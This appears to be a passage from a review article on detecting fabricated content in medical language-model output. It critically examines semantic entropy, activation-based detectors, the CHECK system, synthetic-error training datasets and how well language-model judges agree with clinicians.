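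## How is fabrication detected when there is no patient record to check against?

When a language model answers a general medical question, there is no patient record to check the answer against. A model that drafts a report from a chest X-ray has a source, but the image contains no sentences to compare with the report. Detectors for both kinds of text either check the claims against outside medical knowledge or look for statistical signs of uncertainty in the model's output.

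### Checking answers against medical knowledge

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 8,573 questions drawn from biomedical research papers. GPT-4o split each answer into atomic claims, and a second model with access to web search labelled each claim true or false. Web search covers far more topics than a curated medical database, but the label depends on which pages the search finds.

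Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used seven agents to detect errors. Each agent is a language model prompted to look for one kind of error: false or outdated medical claims, bad citations, faulty reasoning, distortion of facts given in the question, unsafe advice, ignored instructions, or other inaccuracies. A coordinating model always calls the medical-fact and safety agents, calls others when they seem relevant, and combines their findings into a verdict. The paper does not describe a database that the agents consult, so they presumably rely on what the model learned in training.

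On 260 test items, half of them hallucinated, the detector had a recall of 83.2% and a precision of 79.8%. It wrongly flagged about one good answer in five. If only 5% of answers had been hallucinated, fewer than one flag in five would have been correct. The test may have been too easy, because a detector could partly tell the hallucinated answers from the good ones by style. The hallucinated answers came from prompts that had led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into errors, while the good answers were near-ideal responses vetted by physicians.

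Pan and colleagues built the detector for a red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately try to make models fail. They report that 15 models hallucinated on 74% of the difficult prompts on average. Yet the nine proprietary models averaged 62.6% and the six open ones 72.5%, which gives an overall average of only 66.6%. A correction for the detector's own errors probably explains the gap. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the usual correction is

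true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

or (0.666 − 0.20) / (0.832 − 0.20) = 0.74. The prompts were chosen for their difficulty, so this is not the rate for ordinary health questions.

### Semantic entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the model will almost always continue the same way. If several tokens have similar probabilities, the continuation depends partly on chance. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

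entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*.

High entropy can mean that the model is guessing, or that there are several good ways to say the same thing. A model might be equally likely to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", and the choice doesn't affect the answer's accuracy.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this problem by measuring entropy over meanings. They have the model answer the same question several times, then use a language model to group answers that imply each other. The detector then calculates entropy from the share of answers in each group.

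One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. Suppose that a model answers ten times, with six answers naming G12C and four naming G12D. Using logarithms to base 10, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.29.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
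|---|---|
| All name G12C, each in different words | 0 |
| Six name G12C, four name G12D | 0.29 |
| Each names a different protein | 1 |

Counting exact wordings instead of meanings would give an entropy of 1 in the first row too, and the detector would flag a consistent, correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues scored their method, semantic entropy, by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. One of the question sets covered the life sciences.

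Regenerating a whole paragraph works less well because the model may mention different facts each time. The researchers therefore split longer texts into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared repeated answers to each question.

### Repeated answers about medical images

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times, and the filter withheld the answer if semantic entropy was above 0.3. The last two rows below are calculated from the published results.

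| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions still answered | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers withheld (recall) | 77% | 50% |
| Right answers withheld (false-alarm rate) | 30% | 12% |

The paper's text gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering, but its own breakdown adds up to 68.3%.

The filter helped both models, but it let half of GPT-4.1's wrong answers through, partly because of the threshold. Wienholt and colleagues call 0.3 strict, but if nine of the 15 answers agree on one response and the other six agree on another, the entropy is 0.29 and the answer passes. GPT-4.1's answers varied less than GPT-4o's, so a hospital would need to set a separate threshold for each model.

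The method cost about $0.72 per question. Of that, $0.61 went on comparing the 15 answers with one another, which took 210 checks. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which takes 28 checks when all 15 answers agree.

A model can also give consistent answers without using the image much. *VIHD* (2026) describes a method that generates a second set of answers with parts of the image masked, then calculates entropy from both sets.

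### Reading the model's activations

Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes each token. A detector can learn which patterns of activations tend to accompany errors.

*ReXTrust* detects fabricated findings in chest X-ray reports written by a model called MedVersa. Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) split each report into findings, such as "There is pneumonia", and took the activations for each finding from one of MedVersa's middle layers. GPT-4o labelled the findings by comparing them with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, and the researchers trained a small network on data from 231 patients to predict those labels. Once trained, ReXTrust needs only MedVersa's activations, so it can check a finding without a radiologist's report.

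On another 58 patients, ReXTrust had an AUC of 0.875. Token entropy scored 0.736, and RadFlag, which compares repeated reports on the same image, scored 0.800. ReXTrust did slightly better on clinically important findings, at 0.896, but its performance varied by type of finding. Its F1 score was 0.91 for findings that mentioned pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and 0.58 for tubes. A pneumothorax or a misplaced breathing tube can be an emergency. These F1 scores exclude the findings on which ReXTrust was least certain.

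The labels are imperfect too. GPT-4o labeled a finding as hallucinated unless the radiologist's report fully supported it, so a real abnormality that the radiologist didn't mention would count as an error.

ReXTrust's lead doesn't prove that activations contain much information that outputs lack, because ReXTrust was trained on labelled examples of MedVersa's errors, while entropy and RadFlag were not. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a fairer comparison on general tasks. They combined the signals available from a model's output into one strong detector, then added hidden states, which raised AUC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

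Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained simple detectors on the activations of four open models answering medical questions. The detectors used activations from just before the model began its answer, and their AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. They couldn't have checked the answer's content, so they were probably recognizing questions the model tends to get wrong. Changing the activations associated with errors didn't reliably correct the answers.

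### CHECK

CHECK, a system from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and the University of California, San Francisco, combines a medical database with a statistical classifier. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (*Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, 2025) tested it mainly on questions about clinical trials. They built the database by using a Llama model to turn records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, into structured summaries. It covers 68,152 trials with published results.

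A language-model judge, Llama 3.3, checks each answer against the database twice, first for whether the database supports the answer and then for whether it contradicts it. The two results give four possible labels.

| Supported? | Contradicted? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact |
| No | Yes | Hallucination |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error, possibly due to a conflict within the database |
| No | No | Coverage gap |

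The classifier doesn't use the database. It runs the finished answer through five open models and records the probability that each gives to every token. From these probabilities it calculates entropy and how much the models disagree. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

where *P* and *Q* are two models' probabilities for the same next token. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. If one gives G12C a probability of 0.9 and G12D 0.1, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.50 with base-10 logarithms. Each model strongly favours one answer, so entropy alone could miss the problem, but the disagreement reveals that at least one of them is wrong.

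The classifier summarizes these measurements across the whole answer and estimates the probability that the answer is hallucinated. CHECK then compares this estimate with the database label.

| Database label | Classifier | Suggested meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | The answer is correct | Accept |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | The answer is wrong | Flag, and possibly regenerate |
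| Hallucination | Fact | The model may have learned a falsehood from its training data | Send to an expert |
| Fact | Hallucination | The answer may contain a reasoning error | Send to an expert |
| Coverage gap | Either | The database cannot settle the question | Use the classifier's verdict until an expert confirms it |

Experts' corrections then go back into the database and the classifier's training data. The suggested meanings are only hypotheses. For example, when the database label is "hallucination" and the classifier's label is "fact", the database may be out of date or the judge may have misread it.

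The researchers tested this arrangement on coverage gaps. People reviewed the ten answers that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinated and the ten it rated least likely, and their labels matched the classifier's on 19 of the 20. That is encouraging, but these were its most confident predictions, and borderline cases are probably much harder.

### CHECK's detection scores

The classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on answers about clinical trials and 0.96 on descriptions of diseases drawn from UMLS, but its classifications on the two sets were very different.

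| | Clinical trials | UMLS diseases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 66% | 97% |
| Precision | 79% | 79% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 21% |

AUC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but recall and the false-alarm rate also depend on the score at which it starts flagging them. On the trial questions, the classifier missed 28 of 82 hallucinations. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

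The classifier's training may also have made the trial test easier. Most of its factual examples were answers Llama wrote with a full summary of the trial, while many of its hallucination examples were answers Llama wrote from the title alone. The classifier could have learned to recognize signs of a missing summary, such as vagueness, as well as signs of falsehood.

In the UMLS test, GPT-4o wrote the false descriptions and was told to include clear errors that a medical professional would recognize. The classifier also did worse on atomic claims than on whole answers, with an AUC of 0.90 for trials and 0.76 for UMLS.

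On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, CHECK's AUC was 0.95. The "hallucinations" were the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, so the test measured whether CHECK could recognize a correct exam answer. For HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, GPT-4o created the hallucinations by rewriting good answers as false ones. A version of CHECK classified 98.4% of the answers correctly. GPT-4o got 96.2% when simply asked whether each answer contained a hallucination, with a majority vote over five rewordings of the question, so most of the planted errors must have been fairly easy to spot.

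### Why did Llama's hallucination rate fall from 31% to 0.3%?

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that CHECK cut Llama 3.3's hallucination rate on clinical-trial questions from 31% to 0.3%. The rate fell because Llama received more information before it answered, not because errors were detected afterwards. Llama answered 15 questions about each of 100 trials under three conditions, and the database check labelled the results.

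| What Llama received | Facts | Hallucinations | Coverage gaps | Judgment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full raw record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

Replacing the raw record with the curated summary accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall in hallucinations, reducing them from about 54 to about five in 1,500 answers. It also left far fewer answers that could not be confirmed or refuted using the database.

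The test strongly favoured the summaries. Their 15 numbered headings match the 15 questions, so Llama mostly had to find the right heading and repeat what was under it. The judge then checked the answer against the same database of summaries. If a summary was wrong, the judge would count an answer that copied the mistake as a fact.

One published example of the risk is a machine-written conclusion about a trial of an experimental treatment for children's brain tumours. The conclusion calls the trial successful in "demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the treatment, but the trial had only 11 patients and no comparison group, so it could not show this.

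*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* offers better support for the general idea of supplying reference material. An AI system reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information, and human raters judged the hallucinations. The information reduced the share of prescriptions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. Most of the remaining errors concerned drug interactions, often in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

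### Confident errors

Uncertainty-based detection assumes that a model with no firm basis for an answer will give different answers from one attempt to the next. This is a reasonable way to catch guesses, but a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

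The radiology results suggest that consistent errors are common on hard questions. When asked what abnormality an image showed, GPT-4.1 was right 12.8% of the time. Filtering left 31 of the 125 questions, but accuracy did not improve, as only three of the remaining answers were right (9.7%).

Missing information may not make a model less confident either. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed clinical details from 500 medical questions and found that models became less accurate but not correspondingly less confident. A model can also make a confident error without having learned a falsehood. *HACK* (2025) examines cases in which a model consistently answers a direct question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the prompt is different.

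Comparing several models helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Three of CHECK's five models are versions of Llama, and a fourth, Nemotron, is based on Llama. If treatment guidelines changed after these models were trained, all of them might confidently repeat the old advice. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that catching such errors requires a database or an expert, so the classifier can't replace the database check.

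### Closed models

Many companies don't give users access to their models' activations, and some don't provide token probabilities either. A hospital that buys such a model could not use ReXTrust's method without the developer's cooperation. It could still ask the model the same question repeatedly and calculate semantic entropy, which requires only the answers.

Another option is to run the closed model's text through an open model. On HealthBench, CHECK used Llama models to get the probabilities for answers written by GPT-4o. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) similarly uses one model's hidden states to locate hallucinated passages in another's text.

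Using a second model gets around the lack of access to the first, but it measures how probable the text is under the second model, not how uncertain the first model was when writing it. An open model trained on little text about a rare disease may assign a low probability to a true statement about it, and the detector would then raise a false alarm.

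## Can detectors be built with fewer clinician labels?

Researchers can train a hallucination detector on hundreds of thousands of examples that no clinician has labelled. They create the errors artificially, so they know which statements are wrong. But they still need expert annotation to establish whether a detector that finds artificial errors also finds the ones language models make in ordinary use.

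### Planting errors in correct text

The simplest method is to take a correct text and have a language model put a mistake in it. Agarwal and colleagues built MedHalu this way from 2,077 health questions with reliable answers. They added no error to 538 of the answers. For the rest, they gave GPT-3.5 the question and correct answer and prompted it to write a plausible wrong answer that contradicted medical knowledge, contradicted itself or strayed from the question.

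These labels cost almost nothing, but some are doubtful. For example, one answer of the third type, to a question about hydrogen peroxide drops and a broken ear drum, is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." That is unhelpful but not false, so a reader could reasonably not flag it.

The medically trained annotators described earlier therefore checked 500 of the answers, with three annotators per answer. The researchers also tested 30 laypeople and three language models. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers.

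| Judge | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasons | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

All three models did worse than the experts, and on two of the three question sets they also did worse than the laypeople. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The experts reported looking things up on trusted sites such as UpToDate and the NHS website, while the models had to rely on their training. The models also had to look for deviations from the correct answer, which their prompt did not include.

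For the last row, the researchers asked experts to explain their verdicts and added these explanations to GPT-4's prompt. Its macro-F1 rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. This saves no expert time, because an expert has to read and judge each answer before GPT-4 does.

The gain on HealthQA also looks less impressive when hallucinated and correct answers are considered separately. About three-quarters of the HealthQA answers contain a planted error, so the published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4 alone flagged about 47% of the hallucinated answers and 13% of the correct ones. With the experts' reasons, it flagged nearly all the hallucinated answers but also almost three-quarters of the correct ones. On the other two question sets, the reasons did help GPT-4 tell right answers from wrong ones.

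The paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but its three models date from 2023 or earlier, so its results are poor evidence of how well current models would do.

### A training set of 829,000 statements

MedHalu is too small to train a detector from scratch. The similarly named *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset, built by converting five existing medical datasets into 828,974 statements. Each statement is labelled true or false, often with a passage to check it against.

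| Original material | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | The right answer, rewritten as a sentence | A wrong option, rewritten as a sentence |
| Clinical notes with extracted facts | A fact from the note | The same kind of fact from another patient's note |
| Sentence pairs | A sentence that the first one implies | A sentence that the first one contradicts |
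| Summaries of research articles | The original summary | The summary with one sentence changed to contradict the article |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the rewriting and then judged each new statement. The researchers discarded statements where the model's judgment differed from the label. This removed none of the statements from one dataset but 18% from another. It probably left in some mistakes that the model made and then failed to detect.

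Two of the paper's co-authors, PhD students in the medical field, checked the labels on 400 statements. One accepted 86% of the labels and the other 96%. Many of the rejected labels were for statements that were true at one point in a patient's illness but false at another. If the average acceptance rate of 91% holds for the whole dataset, roughly 75,000 labels are wrong or too vague to use.

Training on this material raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.90 on held-out statements of the same kind. A model almost nine times its size scored 0.87 without this training.

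### Clues in the writing style

A detector can score well on planted errors without checking any facts. In one earlier dataset, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (*MEDFABRIC and ETHER*, 2026) ran one such pair through an online tool that estimates whether text is AI-written. The tool gave the false answer a 72% chance of being AI-written and the correct answer a 3% chance. A detector trained on pairs like this could learn to tell AI writing from human writing instead of learning to find errors.

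Kwok and colleagues built a dataset, MedFabric, to remove this clue. They first had GPT-4o rewrite each correct answer in its own style. They then gave it the supporting evidence and had it make the answer false by changing as little as a single word, such as "with head injuries" to "without head injuries". Software rejected any version that differed too much from the original. Finally, the researchers showed both answers to a language-model judge and kept the pair only if the judge chose the false one. This left 646 pairs.

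Style seems to have inflated earlier scores. Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.70 on the earlier dataset, 0.60 after a language model rewrote that dataset's correct answers, and 0.42 on MedFabric. The drop to 0.42 is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately kept the pairs that fooled a judge.

Three annotators with biomedical training checked 120 of the pairs at $50 an hour. They disagreed on 73, which the team settled by checking the full source documents. The final review confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the 120. Most of the others were plausible additions that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and the annotators had not considered these errors.

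The paper also introduces a detector, ETHER. It puts an answer into a table that lists medical terms and what the answer claims about each, then makes two copies with different words hidden. A language model fills the gaps with wording from retrieved evidence, and differences between the completed copies suggest an error. In an early version of the paper, ETHER had an F1 of 0.61, compared with an average of 0.44 for the detectors tested. In the current version, a detector with the same design, now called WEFT, scores 0.57, which is ten points above an earlier graph-based method but no better than a one-line prompt with a few examples.

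The evidence given to a detector mattered far more than its design.

| Passage supplied | GPT-4o, macro-F1 | Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| A wrong one | 0.47 | 0.35 |

This suggests that the models in the MedHalu test did badly partly because they were given no reference text. It also means that a score obtained with the right passage is weak evidence of how well a system will perform if its search often returns the wrong one.

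Kwok and colleagues also had the annotators pick out the false answer in each of the 120 pairs. Their majority verdict scored 0.53, close to chance. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to the snippets the annotators read, which often lacked the information needed to expose the error. But GPT-4o, which had written both answers in every pair, scored 0.90 with retrieved passages, so either its passages contained more information or it detected traces of its own editing.

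### Removing facts from the source

Planted errors usually contradict the source, but language models also invent facts that the source never mentions. MedHal's sentence pairs include few examples of these invented facts because Lamarche and colleagues dropped every pair labelled neutral, meaning that one sentence neither implied nor contradicted the other.

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues at Amazon (2025) produced unsupported facts by changing the source and leaving the summary alone. They started with the consultation transcripts and notes in ACI-Bench, which Fox and colleagues also audited. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each note into atomic facts and choose *N* unrelated ones. A language model then rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts while keeping the conversation natural.

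In one example, a patient complains of knee pain and the note records it. The conversation is then rewritten so that the patient no longer mentions the knee, which makes "knee pain" in the note a hallucination. Because the note hasn't changed, a detector can't identify the hallucination from the note's style.

The resulting dataset, Leave-N-out, has 570 edited transcripts. Medical scribes, who are trained to write clinical notes but aren't usually clinicians, checked that each fact had been fully removed. They corrected only 428 lines, or 0.75 per transcript, but had to look through whole transcripts to find where a fact remained.

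The method assumes that the original notes were faithful, but Fox and colleagues' audit suggests that many were not. The audit found roughly three errors or unsupported statements per note. If even half of these are real, the note already contains one or two hallucinations before any facts are removed from the transcript, which adds noise to the count.

### Machine-made labels with a consistency filter

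In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method called MedVAL to train models to grade how dangerous a text's errors are. The training data contained no physician labels.

1. GPT-4o writes two outputs from the same input, such as a radiology report. One is meant to be correct, and the other is meant to have errors of a randomly chosen severity.
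2. GPT-4o, now acting as the validator, grades the damage in both.
3. A filter keeps the example if the grades are close to the intended severity.
4. A second model trains on the validator's grades for the remaining examples.

Severity has four levels, from 0 (no risk) through 0.33 and 0.67 to 1 (high risk). If *d* is the intended damage, *c* the grade for the clean output and *p* the grade for the damaged one, then

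consistency = 1 − [*c*² + (*p* − *d*)² + (*p* − *c* − *d*)²] / 6.

The researchers kept examples with a consistency score of at least 0.9, which is a fairly lenient threshold. Suppose the intended damage is 0.67 (moderate risk), but the validator grades the clean output 0 and the damaged one 0.33 (low risk). The consistency is 1 − (0 + 0.34² + 0.34²) / 6, or about 0.96, so the example stays in. The new model then learns from it that the damaged output is low-risk, which counts as safe, although the generator was told to make it unsafe.

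Even so, all four models graded risk better when trained on the 1,131 examples the filter kept than when trained on all 2,000. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, improved from an F1 of 0.33 to 0.43 on the four-level scale.

To test the method, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, three of which were absent from the training data. The table shows how well four of the five models separated unsafe outputs from safe ones before and after training.

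| Model | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% | 0.153 → 0.809 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% | 0.800 → 0.823 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% → 84.8% | 19.3% → 16.9% | 0.809 → 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% | 0.858 → 0.849 |

Aali and colleagues emphasize that the average F1 rose from 66% to 83%. Almost four-fifths of that gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which had flagged almost nothing before training. GPT-4o improved at four-level grading but missed more of the unsafe outputs (20.8%, up from 16.5%), which is a worse result for a safety check. The method is more useful for hospitals that want a small model they can run themselves, since Qwen3-4B came within a few points of GPT-4o's F1 after training.

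The test labels come from physicians, but most of the errors they graded were artificial. The researchers had prompted the models to make errors in about three-quarters of the test outputs, using the same instructions as in training. The models didn't always make the requested errors and also made some unprompted ones, so the test mixes the two kinds without separating them.

### From artificial to natural errors

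BN and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of error. For the natural errors, they had four language models summarize consultations and asked clinical scribes to classify every statement as correct, a hallucination, an unsupported inference or a misunderstanding. They then calculated the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors in the text, where 1 means the score rises exactly in line with the number of errors and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

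| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC (zero-shot) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Claude, one prompt to count errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude, comparison of two fact lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| BioBERT, comparison of two fact lists | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The first three detectors are general-purpose tools. FENICE had the highest correlation of all 19 methods on the removed facts but was nearly useless on natural errors. BN and colleagues suggest that it reacts to the large changes in the rewritten transcripts, which natural errors don't involve.

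The researchers developed the last two methods themselves. In both, Claude lists the facts in the transcript and in the note. Then either Claude or BioBERT, a small network trained on biomedical text, looks for facts in the note with no match in the transcript. These methods held up much better. Surprisingly, when Claude compared the note's facts with the full transcript instead of the list of its facts, the correlation on natural errors fell to 0.16.

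The researchers correctly conclude that success on controlled errors does not reliably predict success on natural ones. The controlled test is still useful, because results on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.65 across all 19 methods. A method that fails on removed facts will probably fail on natural errors too. Part of the drop in performance on natural errors may also come from the labels, since the natural set counts inferences and misunderstandings as errors, while Leave-N-out contains only missing facts.

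Even the best correlation, 0.37, is modest, since it means the detector's score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. The correlation also doesn't measure how many errors a clinician would miss by relying on the detector.

Lamarche and colleagues provide a second test. They ran their trained detectors on 170 statements from BN and colleagues' natural set, on the machine-written patient summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues had annotated, and on 328 sentences from MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes in which medical students had inserted errors by hand. The table gives macro-F1 before and after training on MedHal.

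| Detector | Planted, MedHal | Planted, MEDEC | Natural, consultations | Natural, patient summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.37 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| FaithLens (not trained on MedHal) | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

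After training, all three models scored about 0.9 or more on planted errors but between 0.52 and 0.69 on natural ones. The paper highlights HallOumi, a general-purpose fact-checking model that improved on every test. But before training, HallOumi labelled almost everything true, and afterwards it scored only slightly higher than an untrained Qwen3-8B on natural errors. Training raised Qwen's score by 13 points on MedHal's planted errors but essentially not at all on the natural ones.

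The table also shows a partial exception to the finding that general-purpose detectors struggle with clinical text. FaithLens, a newer general-purpose tool from 2026, scored highest on the consultations but did badly on the patient summaries.

The very high MEDEC scores probably reflect an easy version of the task. When Aali and colleagues tested GPT-4o on errors from the same collection, its accuracy was only 58% before MedVAL training and 63% afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be that much better than GPT-4o, so the two teams probably set up the task differently.

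Newer models did not clearly do better on the consultation errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scored 0.46, below the older Llama-3-8B. However, Lamarche and colleagues focused on models small enough for a hospital to run, and neither test of natural errors included a 2026 frontier model.

### What is left for clinicians to do

Using artificial errors removes the largest part of the annotation work, which is reading training data to find and label errors. At VeriFact-BHC's rate of 2.4 minutes per statement, one reader would need about 33,000 hours to label MedHal's 828,974 statements. The two students who validated MedHal made 800 judgements, which would take about 32 hours at the same rate.

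The remaining work is mostly checking the dataset. The table also includes a benchmark from *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that tests whether models accept false information planted in medical conversations and in questions about case reports.

| Dataset | Size | Checked by people | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHalu | 2,077 answers | 500 | 30 people with health or medical degrees |
| MedHal | 828,974 statements | 400 | Two PhD students |
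| MedFabric | 646 pairs | 120 | Three annotators with biomedical training |
| Leave-N-out | 570 transcripts | 570 | Medical scribes |
| MedVAL, training | 1,131 examples | None | Nobody |
| MedVAL, test | 840 outputs | 840 | 12 physicians |
| MHB | 4,695 cases | 4,695 | 60 physicians |

The amount of checking depends on how much error the researchers will accept. Lamarche and colleagues tolerate a wrong label in about one statement in eleven, which may be acceptable in training data but would make test results less reliable. Lu and colleagues wanted every case to be sound. A language model wrote their cases and 20,288 scoring criteria. Two physicians reviewed each criterion, and two more joined if they disagreed. This required more than 40,000 judgements, which would take nearly 680 hours at one minute each.

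Checking a planted error is probably quicker than finding a natural one, because the reader knows where to look. The reader may still need the full source, as with the 73 disputed MedFabric pairs. Physicians also helped define MedVAL's risk levels, a small job that machine-made labels don't replace.

Artificial errors cannot replace labelled natural errors in the final test, and so far these test sets are small. The scores on BN and colleagues' consultations are based on 170 statements and have a margin of error of about 0.07, which is too wide to separate the trained HallOumi from the untrained Qwen. Halving that margin would take about four times as many statements, including some 250 more natural errors. If one statement in twenty contains an error, annotators would have to label about 4,900 more statements to find them. With three readers each spending 2.4 minutes per statement, the labelling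 would take roughly 590 hours in total.

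## How well do language-model judges match clinicians, and what do they miss?

Language-model judges often agree with clinicians about the overall quality of a summary. They are less reliable at finding a single fabricated statement, and with ordinary prompts they barely detect omissions.

### Agreement on overall quality

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had language models score summaries of patients' earlier medical visits. Some of the team work for Epic, which sells electronic health record software. The models used PDSQI-9, a scale that covers nine attributes, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, organized and succinct. Eight of the nine are scored from 1 to 5. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which introduced the scale, explains that older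 scales often don't suit machine-written text.

Seven physicians had already scored the summaries, taking about 600 seconds for each. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five scored examples in its prompt, took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, compared with $50 for a physician at $300 an hour. On 40 test summaries, its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with the physicians was 0.818.

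An ICC compares the variation between items with the disagreement between raters. The version in this study is

ICC = (*B* − *E*) / *B*,

where *B* measures how much the average score varies from item to item, and *E* measures how much the raters still disagree after any constant difference between them has dropped out. An ICC of 1 means that the raters' scores rise and fall together exactly.

This version overstates the agreement. A judge that scored every summary one point higher than the physicians did would have a perfect ICC, and o3-mini typically gave either the physicians' score or one point more. The formula also measures the reliability of the average of the physicians' score and the judge's score. For the two scores taken separately, the ICC is (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + *E*), or about 0.69, which is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 that the paper also reports.

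The comparison used the median of the seven physicians' ratings and the median of seven runs of the judge. A single physician's rating and a single run would probably agree less.

The 95% confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is too narrow for 40 data points. Its width is consistent with about 300, so the calculation probably pooled the scores for different attributes. Pooling rewards a judge for reproducing the physicians' general habits, such as scoring one attribute higher than another, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

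An ICC of 0.69 is still respectable, and replacing one of the physicians with o3-mini did not significantly change the panel's reliability. Judges can also do well when they sort answers into clearly defined categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (κ = 0.85) on AI answers to patients' questions about surgery.

High overall agreement with clinicians is weak evidence that a judge can find a fabricated line. If a clear, well-organized summary contains one invented allergy, a physician might lower the score for accuracy while the judge leaves it at 5. The two would still agree on the other eight attributes. Even if the judge did lower its score, the reader wouldn't know which line to correct.

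### Finding fabricated statements

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, tested hallucination detection separately. Six models each summarized the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists, producing 180 summaries. Groups of three radiologists agreed on whether each summary contained information not in the record, and six open models judged the same question.

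Agreement on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the judge and the prompt. The statistic is Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for a correlation. For two sets of ratings,

*W* = (1 + *ρ*) / 2,

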